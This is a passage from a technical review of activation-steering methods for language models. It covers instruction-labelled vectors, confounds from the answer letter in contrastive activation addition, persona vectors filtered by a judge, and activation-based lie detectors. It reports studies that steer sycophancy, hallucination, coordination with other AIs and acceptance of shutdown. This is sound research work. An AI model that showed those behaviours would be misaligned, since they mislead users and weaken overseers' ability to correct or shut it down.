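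The two prompts were now "Give a truthful answer" and "Give an untruthful answer". To build the reading vector, Zou and colleagues placed these prompts before text from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, to keep TruthfulQA questions out of it. They also tested "contrast vectors", computed separately for each input by running the same question and answer under both prompts and taking the difference between the two activations. For the 7B model, they added the contrast vector at every third layer from layer 8 upwards, with a coefficient of 0.25. They started at the lowest of these layers and recomputed the vector for each later one, because changing one layer affects the activations in the layers above it.

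| Llama 2 chat model | Unsteered | Reading vector | Contrast vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 31.0% | 34.1% | 47.9% |
| 13B | 35.9% | 42.4% | 54.0% |

These results are from 2023 and the models are now old, but they are still relevant to what instruction labels capture. The text was identical under both prompts, so neither kind of vector contains a difference in what the model wrote. Both vectors still changed which answers the model preferred, so at least part of what the instruction leaves in the activations affects the output. In the additive model, this corresponds to a positive $\beta$, the effect of a step along $u$.

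It is less clear whether the models became more honest. Zou and colleagues distinguish honesty, which is asserting what one believes, from truthfulness, which is asserting what is true, and TruthfulQA measures truthfulness. A model that had only become less likely to give popular answers would also score higher.

Telling the model directly to be more truthful did not raise its score, according to Zou and colleagues. It may seem strange that a vector made from an instruction should work where the instruction fails. One possible explanation is that the vector depends on both prompts. Let $h$ be the activation without either prompt, and $h^{+}$ and $h^{-}$ the activations with the truthful and untruthful ones. If the truthful prompt changes little, then $h^{+} \approx h$, and steering produces

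$$h + \alpha(h^{+} - h^{-}) \approx h + \alpha(h - h^{-}).$$

This moves the model away from the state that the untruthful prompt induces, which the truthful prompt by itself may not do.

### How much of an instruction fits into one vector?

Contrast vectors, which are computed separately for each input, raised the 7B model's score by 16.9 points, compared with 3.1 for the reading vector. If an instruction added the same $u$ to every activation, all contrast vectors would be equal, and computing one for each input would have no benefit. Some of the gap may arise because the reading vector came from Alpaca text and the contrast vectors from the test questions themselves. Still, a gap this large suggests that the effect of the instruction depends on the text it applies to.

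Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, gave six models the same stories or images under different prompts, such as one asking about a story's topic and another about its emotion. They recorded the activation at the last token of the input and looked for a single mapping that would turn all the activations under one prompt into those under the other. The simplest mapping they tried was a translation, which adds the same vector to every activation. The vector that minimizes the squared error is the difference between the mean activations under the two prompts, which is exactly the direction that instruction labels give.

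Translation, together with a rotation and a uniform change of scale, explained much of the change in activations. Replacing the activation at one layer with its translated version also brought the model's answers closer to those it gave under the other prompt. But a translation moves every point by the same amount, so the distances between points stay the same. It therefore cannot gather the sad stories into one cluster and the happy ones into another, which is roughly what a question about emotion does to the activations. Of the mappings that Cheng and Kriegeskorte tried, the first that nearly recovered this arrangement was a general affine one, which multiplies the activation by a matrix and adds a vector. They prompted the model with different questions rather than requests for honesty or flattery, so the proportions may differ for behaviours, but the limit on what a translation can do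 holds for any instruction.

Contrast vectors avoid part of this problem but need more than three times the computation at inference. Zou and colleagues also trained small adapters to imitate the vectors' effect. The adapters remove nearly all of the extra computation and reached 42.3% and 47.5% on the two models. *Learning to Steer* (2025) takes a similar approach for models that process images and text. It uses a separate pair of prompts for each training input, takes the difference in activations, and then trains a predictor to produce the vector from the input alone, because suitable prompts would not be available for a new input.

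### The case for instruction labels

Labelling by instruction takes little compute. With fixed text, 128 pairs require 256 passes through the model, and the model doesn't have to generate anything. This approach also doesn't need a judge, whose errors could make some labels wrong. Wehner and colleagues say that an advantage of this family of techniques is that they need few examples and, for some methods, no labelled dataset. Zou and colleagues say that labels which don't depend on human ratings avoid the raters' biases. They think this will matter for finding concepts in models that surpass humans.

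Fixed text also keeps the wording the same on both sides, so vocabulary, length and subject match in every pair, not just on average.

In an experiment, the main advantage of labelling by instruction is usually control over the cause. The researcher decides which instruction precedes which text, and nothing else in the input changes, so any systematic difference in the activations is an effect of the instruction. With judge labels, the two groups may also contain different questions.

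### The case against

We can know which instruction a model received without knowing how it affected the model. Telling a model to pretend to be dishonest may make it prepare falsehoods, but it may also change its tone, put it into a storytelling mode, or have some effect we have no name for. All of these effects are part of $u$. The usual worry is that the direction captures "was told to lie" instead of "is lying", but it may also capture something else.

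*Is this lie detector really just a lie detector?*, for example, tests a detector on Mistral-7B, built largely by the method of Zou and colleagues. The detector flagged lies told on request and invented answers to unanswerable questions, such as one about the ingredients of a "Grinmoss Potion". But it also reacted strongly to fiction, simple reasoning and computer code, even when the answers were correct. A request for a Python function that prints "do as i say" ten times triggered it much more strongly than the same request with "hello world". Answering "No" to "Do you like dogs?" also triggered it, but answering "Yes" did not.

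Nobody had told the model to lie in these cases, so the direction captures more than the instruction. It does not measure lying itself, and the post suggests that it detects whenever the model is doing something other than recalling facts. That would fit the training data, in which the honest character recites facts and the dishonest one presumably would not. The pattern varied between models, and in Phi-3 the detector hardly reacted to fiction, code or invented answers.

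A direction built from instruction labels does not always follow the instruction when instruction and behaviour conflict. This matters for the other standard objection, that some labels are wrong about the behaviour because the model didn't comply. In the same post, the author told Mistral-7B to fabricate something about Shakespeare's works, but the model praised his influence on literature, and the detector scored the answer as honest. Phi-3 often refused requests to lie, and the detector often scored the refusals as honest too. When the author started the response with "Sure, here's one:", the model lied and the detector caught it. In these examples, the score followed the behaviour when it conflicted with the instruction. However, there are only a few such cases, and "fabricate something" is worded differently from the instruction in the training data, so its effect on the activations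 may have been too weak to detect. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* reuses the honest and dishonest pairs for a larger test on responses that models wrote themselves.

### Recent work without filtering

Papers still use instruction labels, but only some check the responses. *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (2026) labels by prompt but uses a judge to remove responses that do not match. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) has the model respond to each scenario under an aligned and a malicious system prompt, and labels each response by its system prompt.

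Venkatesh and Kurapath build their directions from pairs of prompts. For truthfulness, one prompt asks for an accurate summary of an event and the other asks for made-up details. The formality pair contrasts drafting a professional email about the quarter's results with texting a friend about them, so the medium and the audience change along with the formality. This matters little for their purpose, which is to show that many different vectors have the same effect on the output, but it would matter to someone who wanted to measure formality.

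*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) labels activations by instruction, probably because this makes it practical to cover many behaviours. It covers 50. For each one, it combines 20 questions with five prompts for the behaviour and five against it, and it describes no filtering of the 200 resulting examples. The results suggest that something other than wrong labels can limit steering. When prompted to imitate public figures such as Marie Curie, Llama 3.1 8B scored 89.1 out of 100, which implies that the model complies readily and that few labels would be wrong. Steering scored only 51.4. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 and prompting 87.9. Bas and Novak's explanation is that a vector can strengthen a tendency but cannot supply knowledge about a person.

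In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) extract directions for eight styles of reasoning, such as planning, exploring and verifying. They contrast responses to system prompts that induce a style with responses to prompts that inhibit it, using 2,000 generations per direction. They follow the persona-vector procedure of Chen and colleagues, but mention using a judge only to choose the layer and coefficient and to label paragraphs afterwards. They don't mention filtering responses with it, or explain why. It could be hard to judge whether a response complied, since one paragraph can plan, explore and verify at once.

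To compare the eight directions with behaviour, Herrmann and colleagues ranked them by how active each was in a paragraph, and checked how high the judge's label for that paragraph came in the ranking. The rankings beat chance in all four models, but only two models' rankings beat a fixed ranking that always puts the most common style first. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the direction for exploring stayed active even though the model's text contained almost no exploration. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that the model may be exploring without writing it down, or that the direction may not be specific to exploring.

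Herrmann and colleagues also found that the eight directions overlap heavily, with an effective dimension between 1.85 and 3.74 depending on the model. The styles themselves may be related, but all eight directions come from the same prompt template, which they suspect contributes to the overlap. Filtering responses with a judge would not fix that, because every response it kept would still come from the same template.

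## What does a direction capture when activations are labelled by the answer token?

Contrastive activation addition (CAA) labels each activation by the answer letter that the experimenter appended to a question. The resulting direction may reflect the letter itself, or whether the letter matches the answer the model would have given. It can't reflect an instruction to behave one way or the other, because the prompt contains none.

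### How CAA builds a direction

Panickssery and colleagues extracted directions for seven behaviours from Llama 2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, using between 290 and 1,000 questions per behaviour. One behaviour is corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction. In a typical question, the model's developers would like it to use more slang, and the model can choose (A) to consent or (B) to refuse.

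As in the dessert example, one copy of the question ends in "(A)" and the other in "(B)". Here the activation at the letter "A" is labelled positive, because "A" is the option to consent, which is the corrigible answer. The direction is the mean of the positive activations minus the mean of the negative ones, taken over all the questions. The directions for different behaviours are rescaled to a common length, so that a coefficient (or "multiplier") of 1 means the same size of step for each, and are then added at the tokens after the user's prompt.

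Everything before the answer letter is identical in the two copies, including the text of both options. Before the first attention layer, the activations at the letter differ only because "A" and "B" are different tokens. The difference can't contain anything about corrigibility until attention has brought in the text of the option the letter refers to.

### An answer the model may not have chosen

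*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), which uses the same method, describes the copy with the positive letter as a sample that illustrates the behaviour. But the experimenter chose that letter, and the model might have picked the other one.

Panickssery and colleagues checked the effect of appending an answer letter by letting the 7B model continue writing after it. The model usually justified the answer, even where it would normally have disagreed. In one example, a Sikh user called Harjit asks which of two statements the model agrees with. After the letter for the statement that living by Sikh scripture is essential, the model writes that "as a Sikh" it completely agrees. After the other letter, it writes that many paths can lead to spiritual fulfilment. The letter therefore influences the text that follows, but it is less clear whether the model treats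 the answer as its own or the user's. The second continuation refers to "the choice you have made", as if Harjit had picked the option.

The activation also depends on whether the model would have chosen the answer. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) appended candidate answers to questions, read the activation at the last token of each answer, and measured each answer's probability under the model. For multiple-choice questions, they averaged over different orders of the options, which reduces the influence of letter preferences. They then trained classifiers to pick the correct answer, some only on pairs where the model already preferred the correct answer and others only on pairs where it preferred the wrong one. All the labels were correct in both cases, but on new questions the first group did better than simply ranking the answers by probability,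 and the second did worse.

Yu and colleagues found a similar result when they steered Gemma-3-4B-PT, a small pretrained model, with a single vector built to favour correct answers. Adding the vector pushed the model towards whichever answer it already favoured, even when that answer was wrong. They conclude that such directions mostly represent how probable an answer is under the model, and appear to represent correctness when the more probable answer is also the correct one.

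If this holds for CAA, its directions contain another unwanted term, which follows the same algebra as the letter term. Let $q$ be the share of questions where the model would have chosen the positive letter. The direction then includes $(2q - 1)$ times the difference between a favoured and an unfavoured answer. Llama 2 13B Chat gave the positive answer an average probability of 0.22 on questions about coordinating with other AI systems and 0.78 on questions about refusal, so the extra term would probably have opposite signs in these two directions. This is only a possibility, because nobody seems to have tested it on CAA's own datasets and the steering result comes from one small model. Balancing the letters would not remove the term, so an experimenter would have to balance the questions by the model's own preference.

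### The original results

Panickssery and colleagues used principal component analysis to project the activations onto two dimensions. The activations for "A" and "B" formed separate clusters at every layer, as expected for two different tokens. Clusters for the behaviour appeared only from about a third of the way up the model, often suddenly. For refusal in the 7B model, for example, they were visible at layer 10 but not at layer 9. The activations in the middle layers, where steering worked best, therefore represented both the letter and the behaviour it stood for.

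The table gives their main results at layer 13 for multipliers of −1, 0 and +1. The multiple-choice scores are the average probability of the answer letter that matches the behaviour, over 50 new questions. To get written answers, they removed the options from the questions (or wrote new questions for sycophancy), and GPT-4 rated each answer from 0 to 10.

| Behaviour | 13B, multiple choice | 7B, multiple choice | 7B, written answers |
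|---|---|---|---|
| AI coordination | 0.20 / 0.22 / 0.39 | 0.15 / 0.30 / 0.75 | 0.58 / 0.26 / 0.94 |
| Corrigibility | 0.45 / 0.57 / 0.83 | 0.20 / 0.64 / 0.91 | 2.30 / 2.82 / 4.70 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 / 0.54 / 0.78 | 0.39 / 0.81 / 0.90 | 2.60 / 3.28 / 3.84 |
| Myopic reward | 0.44 / 0.49 / 0.66 | 0.40 / 0.75 / 0.73 | 0.20 / 1.65 / 4.38 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 / 0.35 / 0.63 | 0.27 / 0.34 / 0.62 | 4.28 / 4.75 / 5.66 |
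| Sycophancy | 0.56 / 0.63 / 0.60 | 0.54 / 0.69 / 0.62 | 0.26 / 0.58 / 1.26 |
| Refusal | 0.56 / 0.78 / 0.86 | 0.42 / 0.74 / 0.89 | 4.60 / 4.62 / 4.62 |

"Myopic reward" means preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. The name "survival instinct" is misleading, since a high score means the model accepts being shut down. Adding the "survival instinct" direction made the model invite the user to unplug it.

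In the 13B model, CAA worked best on corrigibility, where the score was 0.45 with the direction subtracted, 0.57 without steering and 0.83 with the direction added. For sycophancy, the corresponding scores were 0.56, 0.63 and 0.60, so adding the direction slightly lowered the score it should have raised. The 7B model shows the same pattern. Panickssery and colleagues nevertheless describe CAA as consistently steering all seven behaviours in multiple-choice tests.

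The written answers are better evidence about what the directions capture. They contain no "(A)" or "(B)", so a direction that contained only the difference between two letters should not have made them more corrigible or more short-sighted. Most of the directions had the intended effect on the written answers, including the sycophancy direction, which had failed in the multiple-choice test. The refusal direction raised the probability of the refusing option in the 7B model from 0.42 to 0.89, but left the written answers unchanged.

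Activations along these directions also varied with the content of ordinary text. In a reply declining to help hack an Instagram account, the activations at "I cannot help" pointed along the refusal direction, while those at the words describing the hack pointed against it. The answer letters can't explain this difference, though these are selected examples.

A system prompt telling the 13B model to hallucinate barely changed its multiple-choice score (0.52, compared with 0.54 without the prompt), while adding the hallucination direction raised it to 0.78. The direction evidently contains something that this particular instruction did not induce.

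### Randomising the letters

The usual way to keep the letter term out of the direction is to randomise which letter stands for which option. Panickssery and colleagues mention doing this for two benchmarks they used to check for side effects, but not for the questions that produced the directions. Tan and colleagues did it for extraction, on 40 datasets. In many of these, the model reads a statement and answers "Yes" or "No" to whether it would say it. The direction could then capture "Yes" instead of the behaviour, just as it could capture "A", so they randomised both.

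This did not make steering independent of the format. With Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, the same direction often worked better when the positive answer was one letter rather than the other. The letter that worked better varied by dataset, and was "B" for one set of corrigibility questions and "A" for a set about self-awareness. Steering towards "Yes" was generally easier than towards "No".

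Tan and colleagues call this "steerability bias". It affects how much steering adds to the score, so correcting for language models' familiar preference for some letters doesn't remove it. A model that favours "A" starts with a higher score when "A" is the positive answer, but steering could still add the same amount when the positive answer is "B".

Suppose each unit of the multiplier raises the positive answer relative to the negative one by $s$ because of the answer's meaning, and raises "A" relative to "B" by $b$. The total effect is $s + b$ when "A" is the positive answer and $s - b$ when "B" is. With the invented values $s = 0.5$ and $b = 0.8$, the effects are 1.3 and −0.3. The average over balanced questions is still 0.5, so steering appears to work, even though it shifts the model towards the negative answer on the half of the questions where "B" is positive.

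Tan and colleagues found something similar. In several datasets, steering had the opposite of its intended effect on almost half of the questions. Where steering worked poorly on average, its effects often formed two separate clusters. However, the letters and the words "Yes" and "No" explain only part of the variation, and in many datasets most of it remains unexplained. Some of the rest might depend on the model's prior preference, as in the experiments of Yu and colleagues.

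A direction from balanced data can still favour a letter. Balancing removes the letter term, but later layers may not treat the two letters equally when someone adds the direction back in. A corrigible "A" and a corrigible "B" may also have different representations, and their average could push the output towards either letter.

The directions still capture something real about the questions. Datasets whose directions steered well in one model tended to steer well in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77. The ranking of datasets also held up fairly well when Tan and colleagues added prompts for or against the behaviour, with correlations of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) repeated CAA for the original seven behaviours on four models and compared each direction with one built from shuffled labels. Shuffling keeps the same questions and letters but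 breaks the link between the label and the behaviour. The directions built from the unshuffled labels scored much higher on a measure that followed the meaning of the answer, whichever letter it had. So their average effect depends on more than the answer letters, although averages can't rule out the reversals that Tan and colleagues found on individual questions.

### Moving the letters after extraction

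Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, ran the most direct test of whether a direction captures the answer letter or its meaning. They extracted a direction while each letter had a fixed meaning, froze the direction, changed what the letters stood for, and measured whether steering favoured the old letter or the old meaning.

Gao and colleagues' main dataset, NormBank, asks whether a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected in a given context. For example, cooking food on a boat is taboo for the engineer but expected of the chef. During extraction, "A" always means taboo, "B" normal and "C" expected. They take pairs of contexts with different correct answers and subtract the average activation of one group from that of the other. They call the method CAA, but they read the activation at the end of the prompt, just after the word "Answer:", without appending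 a letter. The model is then about to choose, and judging a behaviour to be expected coincides with preparing to write "C", so the direction could contain either.

Suppose the direction leads from taboo to expected, and the letters A, B and C now mean expected, taboo and normal. If the direction captures the meaning, steering should raise "A" relative to "B". If it captures the letters, steering should raise "C" relative to "A", even though "C" now means normal.

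Gao and colleagues ran this test for three pairs of meanings on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, adding the direction about three-quarters of the way through each model's layers. The scores are changes in log odds minus the effect of random vectors of the same length.

| Meanings of A / B / C | Effect on the old letters | Effect on the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo / normal / expected (as extracted) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
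| Expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

Under the original mapping, the letters and the meanings coincide, so the effect on each is 4.63, which multiplies the odds by about 100. A researcher who tested only this mapping would conclude that the direction captures social norms. After one reassignment, the effect on the old letters is still 3.00, or a factor of 20, while the effect on the meaning is −0.33.

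The table also allows a rough estimate of how much of the effect comes from the letters and how much from the meaning, though this is only an illustration and not part of the published analysis. Suppose the direction has a letter effect $L$ and a meaning effect $M$ that add up, and the third option always stays midway between the other two. Averaged over the three pairs of meanings, the effect on the old letters should then be $L$ when two letters trade places and $L - M/2$ when all three move. The effect on the meaning should be $M$ and $M - L/2$ respectively. The three rows in which two letters trade places average 3.63 for the old letters and 0.92 for the meaning. These add up to 4.55, close to the 4.63 under the original mapping. They predict 3.17 and −0.90 for the other two rows, which average 3.04 and −0.65. By this estimate, about four-fifths of the original effect came from the letters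 and one-fifth from the meaning, but the estimate is only approximate because the meaning effect varies a lot between rows.

When Gao and colleagues kept only items that a model answered correctly under all six mappings, the old letters still had the advantage, so confusion about the new mappings alone does not explain it. They also reordered the options and replaced A/B/C with X/Y/Z or 1/2/3. The effect followed the letter more than its position in the list. It was much weaker with new symbols, falling in Mistral from 4.68 with A/B/C to 0.97 with X/Y/Z and 0.32 with numbers. Qwen was an exception in this test, with a larger effect on the meaning (2.20) than on the letters (1.55). A second steering method, which modifies selected attention heads, also favoured the letters in the three models where it worked.

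### A small part of the vector does the work

Gao and colleagues looked for the letter effect by calculating which small changes to the activation would most increase the probability of one letter relative to another. Between 4 and 16 dimensions, depending on the model, captured over 90% of this sensitivity. They then split the steering direction into the parts inside and outside these dimensions.

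The part inside contained 15.4% of the direction's squared norm but retained 96.3% of its effect on the old letters. The rest of the direction, with 84.6% of the squared norm, retained 1.0% of the effect. Comparing this direction with others by cosine similarity would therefore mostly compare components that had almost no effect on the choice of letter.

After the letter component was removed, the remaining part had even less effect on the meaning than the full direction, so the removal did not leave a purer direction for the norm. Gao and colleagues also built a vector from the letter sensitivities alone, without comparing any contexts. At the same length, it had nearly twice the effect of the original direction on the old letters. A vector that contains no information about norms can therefore score highly under a fixed mapping.

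The position and the layer both mattered. When Gao and colleagues read the activation at the end of the scenario, before the options appeared, the effect on the letters fell by 98.3%, but the effect on the meaning was also close to zero. When they added directions of equal length halfway up the models, the effect on the meaning was about twice the effect on the letters, but in higher layers the effect on the letters was larger.

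### Where the meaning wins

The effect on the letters was not always larger than the effect on the meaning. On MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, it was larger in three models, but in Qwen the effect on the meaning was larger under all five reassignments. On Social Chemistry 101, where the model rates actions as bad, OK or good, the average effect on the meaning was larger under every reassignment. The task could explain this, but so could the layer, because Gao and colleagues steered three of the four models at lower layers for this dataset than for NormBank.

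Averaging the NormBank directions extracted under each of the six mappings, which balances the letters, also helped. With this balanced direction, the meaning had the larger effect in Llama and Gemma as well as Qwen, though the letters still had a slightly larger effect in Mistral. A researcher who used the original test to choose between the balanced and unbalanced directions would have picked the wrong one. On that test, the balanced direction had an effect of 1.26, compared with 4.62 for the unbalanced one. But when the model had to answer with the words themselves ("expected" instead of "C"), the balanced direction had an effect of 3.91, compared with 2.85 for the unbalanced one.

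### Does the audit apply to CAA?

The main audit differs from the usual form of CAA because Gao and colleagues extracted the direction under one fixed mapping, without balancing the letters, and read the activation before the answer instead of at an appended letter. The audit therefore does not directly test letter-balanced CAA, and the 96.3% figure should not be applied to that method. Panickssery and colleagues also steered at a lower layer, about 40% of the way up the 7B model, below the range where the letters dominated in the audit.

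Gao and colleagues ran a smaller test on the published CAA directions for Llama 2. When they exchanged "A" and "B" in the test questions, the hallucination and refusal directions kept between 0.94 and 1.10 times their original effect on the intended answer. A push towards one letter would have opposite effects on the intended answer in the two versions of the test, so it would cancel in their average. A large effect remained, which suggests that these two directions mostly follow the meaning of the options. This is compatible with the results of Tan and colleagues, since a direction can follow the meaning on average and still fail on many individual questions. Gao and colleagues could not do the same for sycophancy, because that direction had no reliable positive effect in the original multiple-choice test.

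They then tested all three directions on questions without options, using three language models to judge the answers. The judges' scores correlated at 0.93 with human ratings on a sample of 180 answers. On a scale from 0 to 10, steering raised hallucination by 1.60 and sycophancy by 1.11, but changed refusal by −0.13, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the multiple-choice test, the refusal direction had raised the log odds by about 3.3, while the sycophancy direction had lowered them by 0.48. The 2023 scores showed the same mismatch. The scores from the questions without options are averages over two models. The increase in hallucination came mostly from the 13B model and the increase in sycophancy mostly from the 7B model.

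The refusal direction is the most informative of the three. It still worked in multiple choice when the answer letters swapped places, so the letters probably don't explain its effect there. But it did not make the model refuse more often when writing freely. It therefore seems to capture picking the option that describes a refusal rather than refusing a request. Raj also reports uneven transfer from multiple-choice questions to written answers.

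Using full answers instead of letters avoids the letter problem. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) appends a correct or incorrect written response directly after the question, without listing options, and reads the activation at the last token. The resulting directions steered open-ended answers, and the difference of means was the best method on most datasets. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) combines the activations from all the response tokens. But full answers bring back the differences in wording that single letters avoid, and they are still answers the model might never have written.

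## What does filtering responses by a judge's score change, and what does it leave in?

Chen and colleagues introduced the persona vector method in 2025, and several later papers adapt it. The model writes its own answers and a judge checks them, so the vectors do not depend on answers that the model might never have given. The papers differ most in how they treat answers in which the model did not follow its system prompt, and this choice affects what the direction represents.

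### The persona-vector recipe

Wu and Henriksson (2026), in *Persona Matters*, apply the recipe to seven traits, including sycophancy, humour and evil. For each trait, they use five system prompts that instruct the model to show it and five that instruct the model to show its opposite. One of the sycophancy prompts instructs the model to agree with users' opinions even if accuracy suffers, and the opposite prompts call for candour. They also use 20 questions that could elicit the trait. The question about eating only dessert would suit sycophancy.

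The model answers every question under both kinds of prompt. Five prompts of each kind and 20 questions make 100 combinations per kind, and a researcher can sample each combination several times. A judge, here GPT-4.1-mini, then scores every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait, and separately for coherence. The filter keeps an answer if it scores at least 50 on both. For answers to the candid prompts, the trait is presumably candour. Other versions of the recipe instead require these answers to score below 50 for sycophancy, which has much the same effect.

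The last step is to average the activations over the tokens of each answer that passed the filter, then take the difference of means. Averaging within each answer first gives long and short answers equal weight.

The average leaves out the system prompt's tokens, but the instruction still affects the answer's activations, so its vector $u$ stays in the direction alongside the behaviour's vector $w$. A researcher could try to remove $u$ by deleting the system prompt and teacher-forcing the answers that passed the filter, so that both groups have the same prompt. But the model would then be processing flattery without an instruction to flatter, and its activations might not resemble those of a model that produces flattery without being instructed to.

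### Why coherence has its own score

The coherence score is meant to remove garbled answers, which a trait score alone would let through if they contained enough flattery. If garbled answers were more common on one side of the contrast, the direction would include part of the difference between garbled and ordinary text, and steering with that direction could garble the output.

Filtering applies only to the answers used for extraction, and steering can still produce bad text. Wu and Henriksson added their vectors with a coefficient of 2 while three models answered school questions in science and English. A different judge, GPT-5.2, graded the answers from 0 to 1. In Qwen3-4B, adding the humour vector lowered the average grade by 0.42. Subtracting any of the seven vectors also lowered the grade, so the model did worse even when steering was meant to make it more serious or more factual. The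 failures included invented evidence and leaked planning notes.

The larger Qwen3-32B showed no significant effects. Wu and Henriksson did not rescale the vectors to a common length, so the same coefficient shifts activations more for some traits and models than for others, and some of these shifts may have been too large. The result still shows that coherent answers during extraction do not guarantee coherent answers during steering.

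### What to do with answers that did not follow the prompt

The simplest policy is to discard answers that didn't follow their system prompt. *Behavioral Couplings* does this with a judge that decides only whether each answer followed its prompt. One of the paper's behaviours is a preference for owls, so the positive prompts ask for that preference and the negative ones ask for something else, such as a preference for eagles. The paper doesn't report how many of the 500 answers per side passed the filter. A model will probably claim to like owls nearly every time it is told to, in which case the filter would remove few answers.

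Geng and colleagues also keep only the answers that their judge places at either end of a scale between two opposite traits, such as joyful and miserable. They start with 150 answers for each end, three for each pairing of one of ten scenarios with one of five fictional characters.

Lu and colleagues treat partial compliance as a category of its own. They gave three models 275 roles to play, such as ghost, bard and consultant. Five system prompts and 240 questions produced 1,200 answers per role. The judge graded each answer as follows:

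- 0 if the model refused;
- 1 if it said it could not be the role but could still help;
- 2 if it still identified as an AI but showed some attributes of the role;
- 3 if it played the role fully, for example without mentioning that it was an AI.

For each of 275 roles, answers graded 2 and answers graded 3 went into separate vectors, provided there were at least ten answers with that grade. The maximum was therefore 550 vectors. Llama 3.3 70B produced 377 and Qwen 3 32B produced 463, so many roles had too few answers with one grade or the other.

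Subtracting one of a role's vectors from the other would cancel most of the instruction, but the result would not simply measure how strongly the model plays the role. As worded, the rubric separates a 3 from a 2 mainly by whether the model has stopped calling itself an AI, so the difference between "fully ghost" and "somewhat ghost" may reflect dropping the assistant's identity more than acting like a ghost.

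*What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad, 2026) keeps partially compliant answers but gives them less weight. It extracts directions for six occupational roles, including a corporate lawyer, a cashier and an athlete. Every role gets the same 90 questions, 15 about its own field and 75 about the other roles' fields. The judge grades the answers from 0 to 3. Only coherent answers graded 2 or 3 enter the average, weighted in proportion to their grade.

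This weighting makes very little difference. If 80% of the surviving answers have a 2 and 20% have a 3, their plain average is 2.20. The weighted average is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 2^2 + 0.2 \times 3^2}{0.8 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 3} \approx 2.27.$$

The threshold matters more. In later tests on Qwen2.5-7B, most answers to questions outside the role's field scored 2 in every condition, including the one with no role prompt and no steering. A threshold of 2 therefore accepts many answers much like the model's default ones, and for those questions it is nearly the same as labelling by instruction. Accepting these answers is reasonable, since a lawyer and a cashier may well give similar advice about cell biology, but a score of 2 is then weak evidence that the role affected the answer.

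| Paper | Answers per group | Condition for keeping an answer | Partial compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Behavioral Couplings* | 500 | Follows its system prompt | Yes-or-no decision |
| Wu and Henriksson | From 5 prompts and 20 questions | At least 50 out of 100 for both trait and coherence | Kept from 50 upwards |
| Geng and colleagues | 150 | Near one end of a 0–100 scale | Discarded |
| Lu and colleagues | 1,200 | Grade 2 or 3 | Separate vector |
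| Sampedro Mazon and colleagues | 90 | Grade 2 or 3, and coherent | Lower weight |

### Using every score

Another approach is to keep all the answers and fit a regression that estimates how the activation changes as the judge's score rises. If the score is yes or no, the slope equals the difference between the mean activations of all high-scoring and all low-scoring answers, which was $0.63u + w$ in the earlier worked example. With graded scores, an answer at 55 has less influence than one at 95, and there is no threshold to choose.

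The researcher can also include the instruction as a second predictor in the regression, which means fitting the additive model. With all 1,000 answers of the worked example, this would give separate estimates of $u$ and $w$. The estimate of $w$ would have about 1.5 times the variance it would have if instruction and behaviour were unrelated, which is a modest increase. Separating them is possible only because the data include the 225 answers that judge filtering would discard.

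The regression works only if the model sometimes disobeys the instruction or shows the behaviour unprompted, and the same is true of judge labels within one instruction group. It also assumes that the scores are accurate. If they are noisy, the estimate of $w$ shrinks, and because the instruction predicts the behaviour, the estimate of $u$ absorbs part of $w$.

### What does the contrast leave in?

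Sampedro Mazon and colleagues contrast each role with the model's default response, rather than with an opposite as Chen and colleagues do for traits. For each question, they subtract the activation the model produces when it answers the same question under its default prompt. This removes the subject of the question, even if the filter has discarded different questions for different roles. But, as with Xu and Sun's neutral prompt, it leaves in what the instructions share, which here is the effect of receiving any role at all.

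All six vectors share a common direction, which accounts for 36% to 76% of each vector's squared length in Qwen and 65% to 84% in Llama-3.1-8B. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues do not identify what this direction represents, although they rule out answer length and a formatting instruction that every prompt contained. In Qwen, the role prompt also replaces a line about the model's identity in the default prompt, so the vectors may partly represent the absence of that line. Llama has no such line, and its shared part is larger, so the missing line can't be the whole explanation.

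The part that role vectors share contributes little to steering. Adding a whole role vector to Qwen raised the proportion of answers fully in role by 22.8 percentage points. Adding only the role-specific part raised it by 16.9 points, and adding only the shared part raised it by 4.4, even though the shared part was slightly longer on average as added. So a direction built from answers that passed a judge can consist largely of this shared part, which barely affects the behaviour.

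A judge also checks only the behaviour it was asked about. *Behavioral Couplings* trained models on documents about a fictitious character that loves both owls and acacia trees. Adding a vector for liking owls then made the models name the acacia as their favourite tree in up to 60% of answers, compared with none without that training. The effect remained after the acacia direction was removed from the owl vector, which suggests that the connection arises in the models' later computation and that filtering the extraction data could not remove it.

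### When the model refuses the role

All of these methods need at least some answers in which the model shows the trait, but models often refuse to show harmful traits. Geng and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a set of trait scales, 54 of which had one end that was morally worse than the other. On 18 of those 54, fewer than ten of the 150 answers for the worse end passed the filter when the system prompt named only the trait.

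| System prompt names | Scales with enough answers at both ends | Harmful ends with too few answers |
|---|---|---|
| The trait only | 255 of 402 | 18 of 54 |
| A fictional character only | 310 of 402 | 5 of 54 |
| The character and the trait | 385 of 402 | 0 of 54 |

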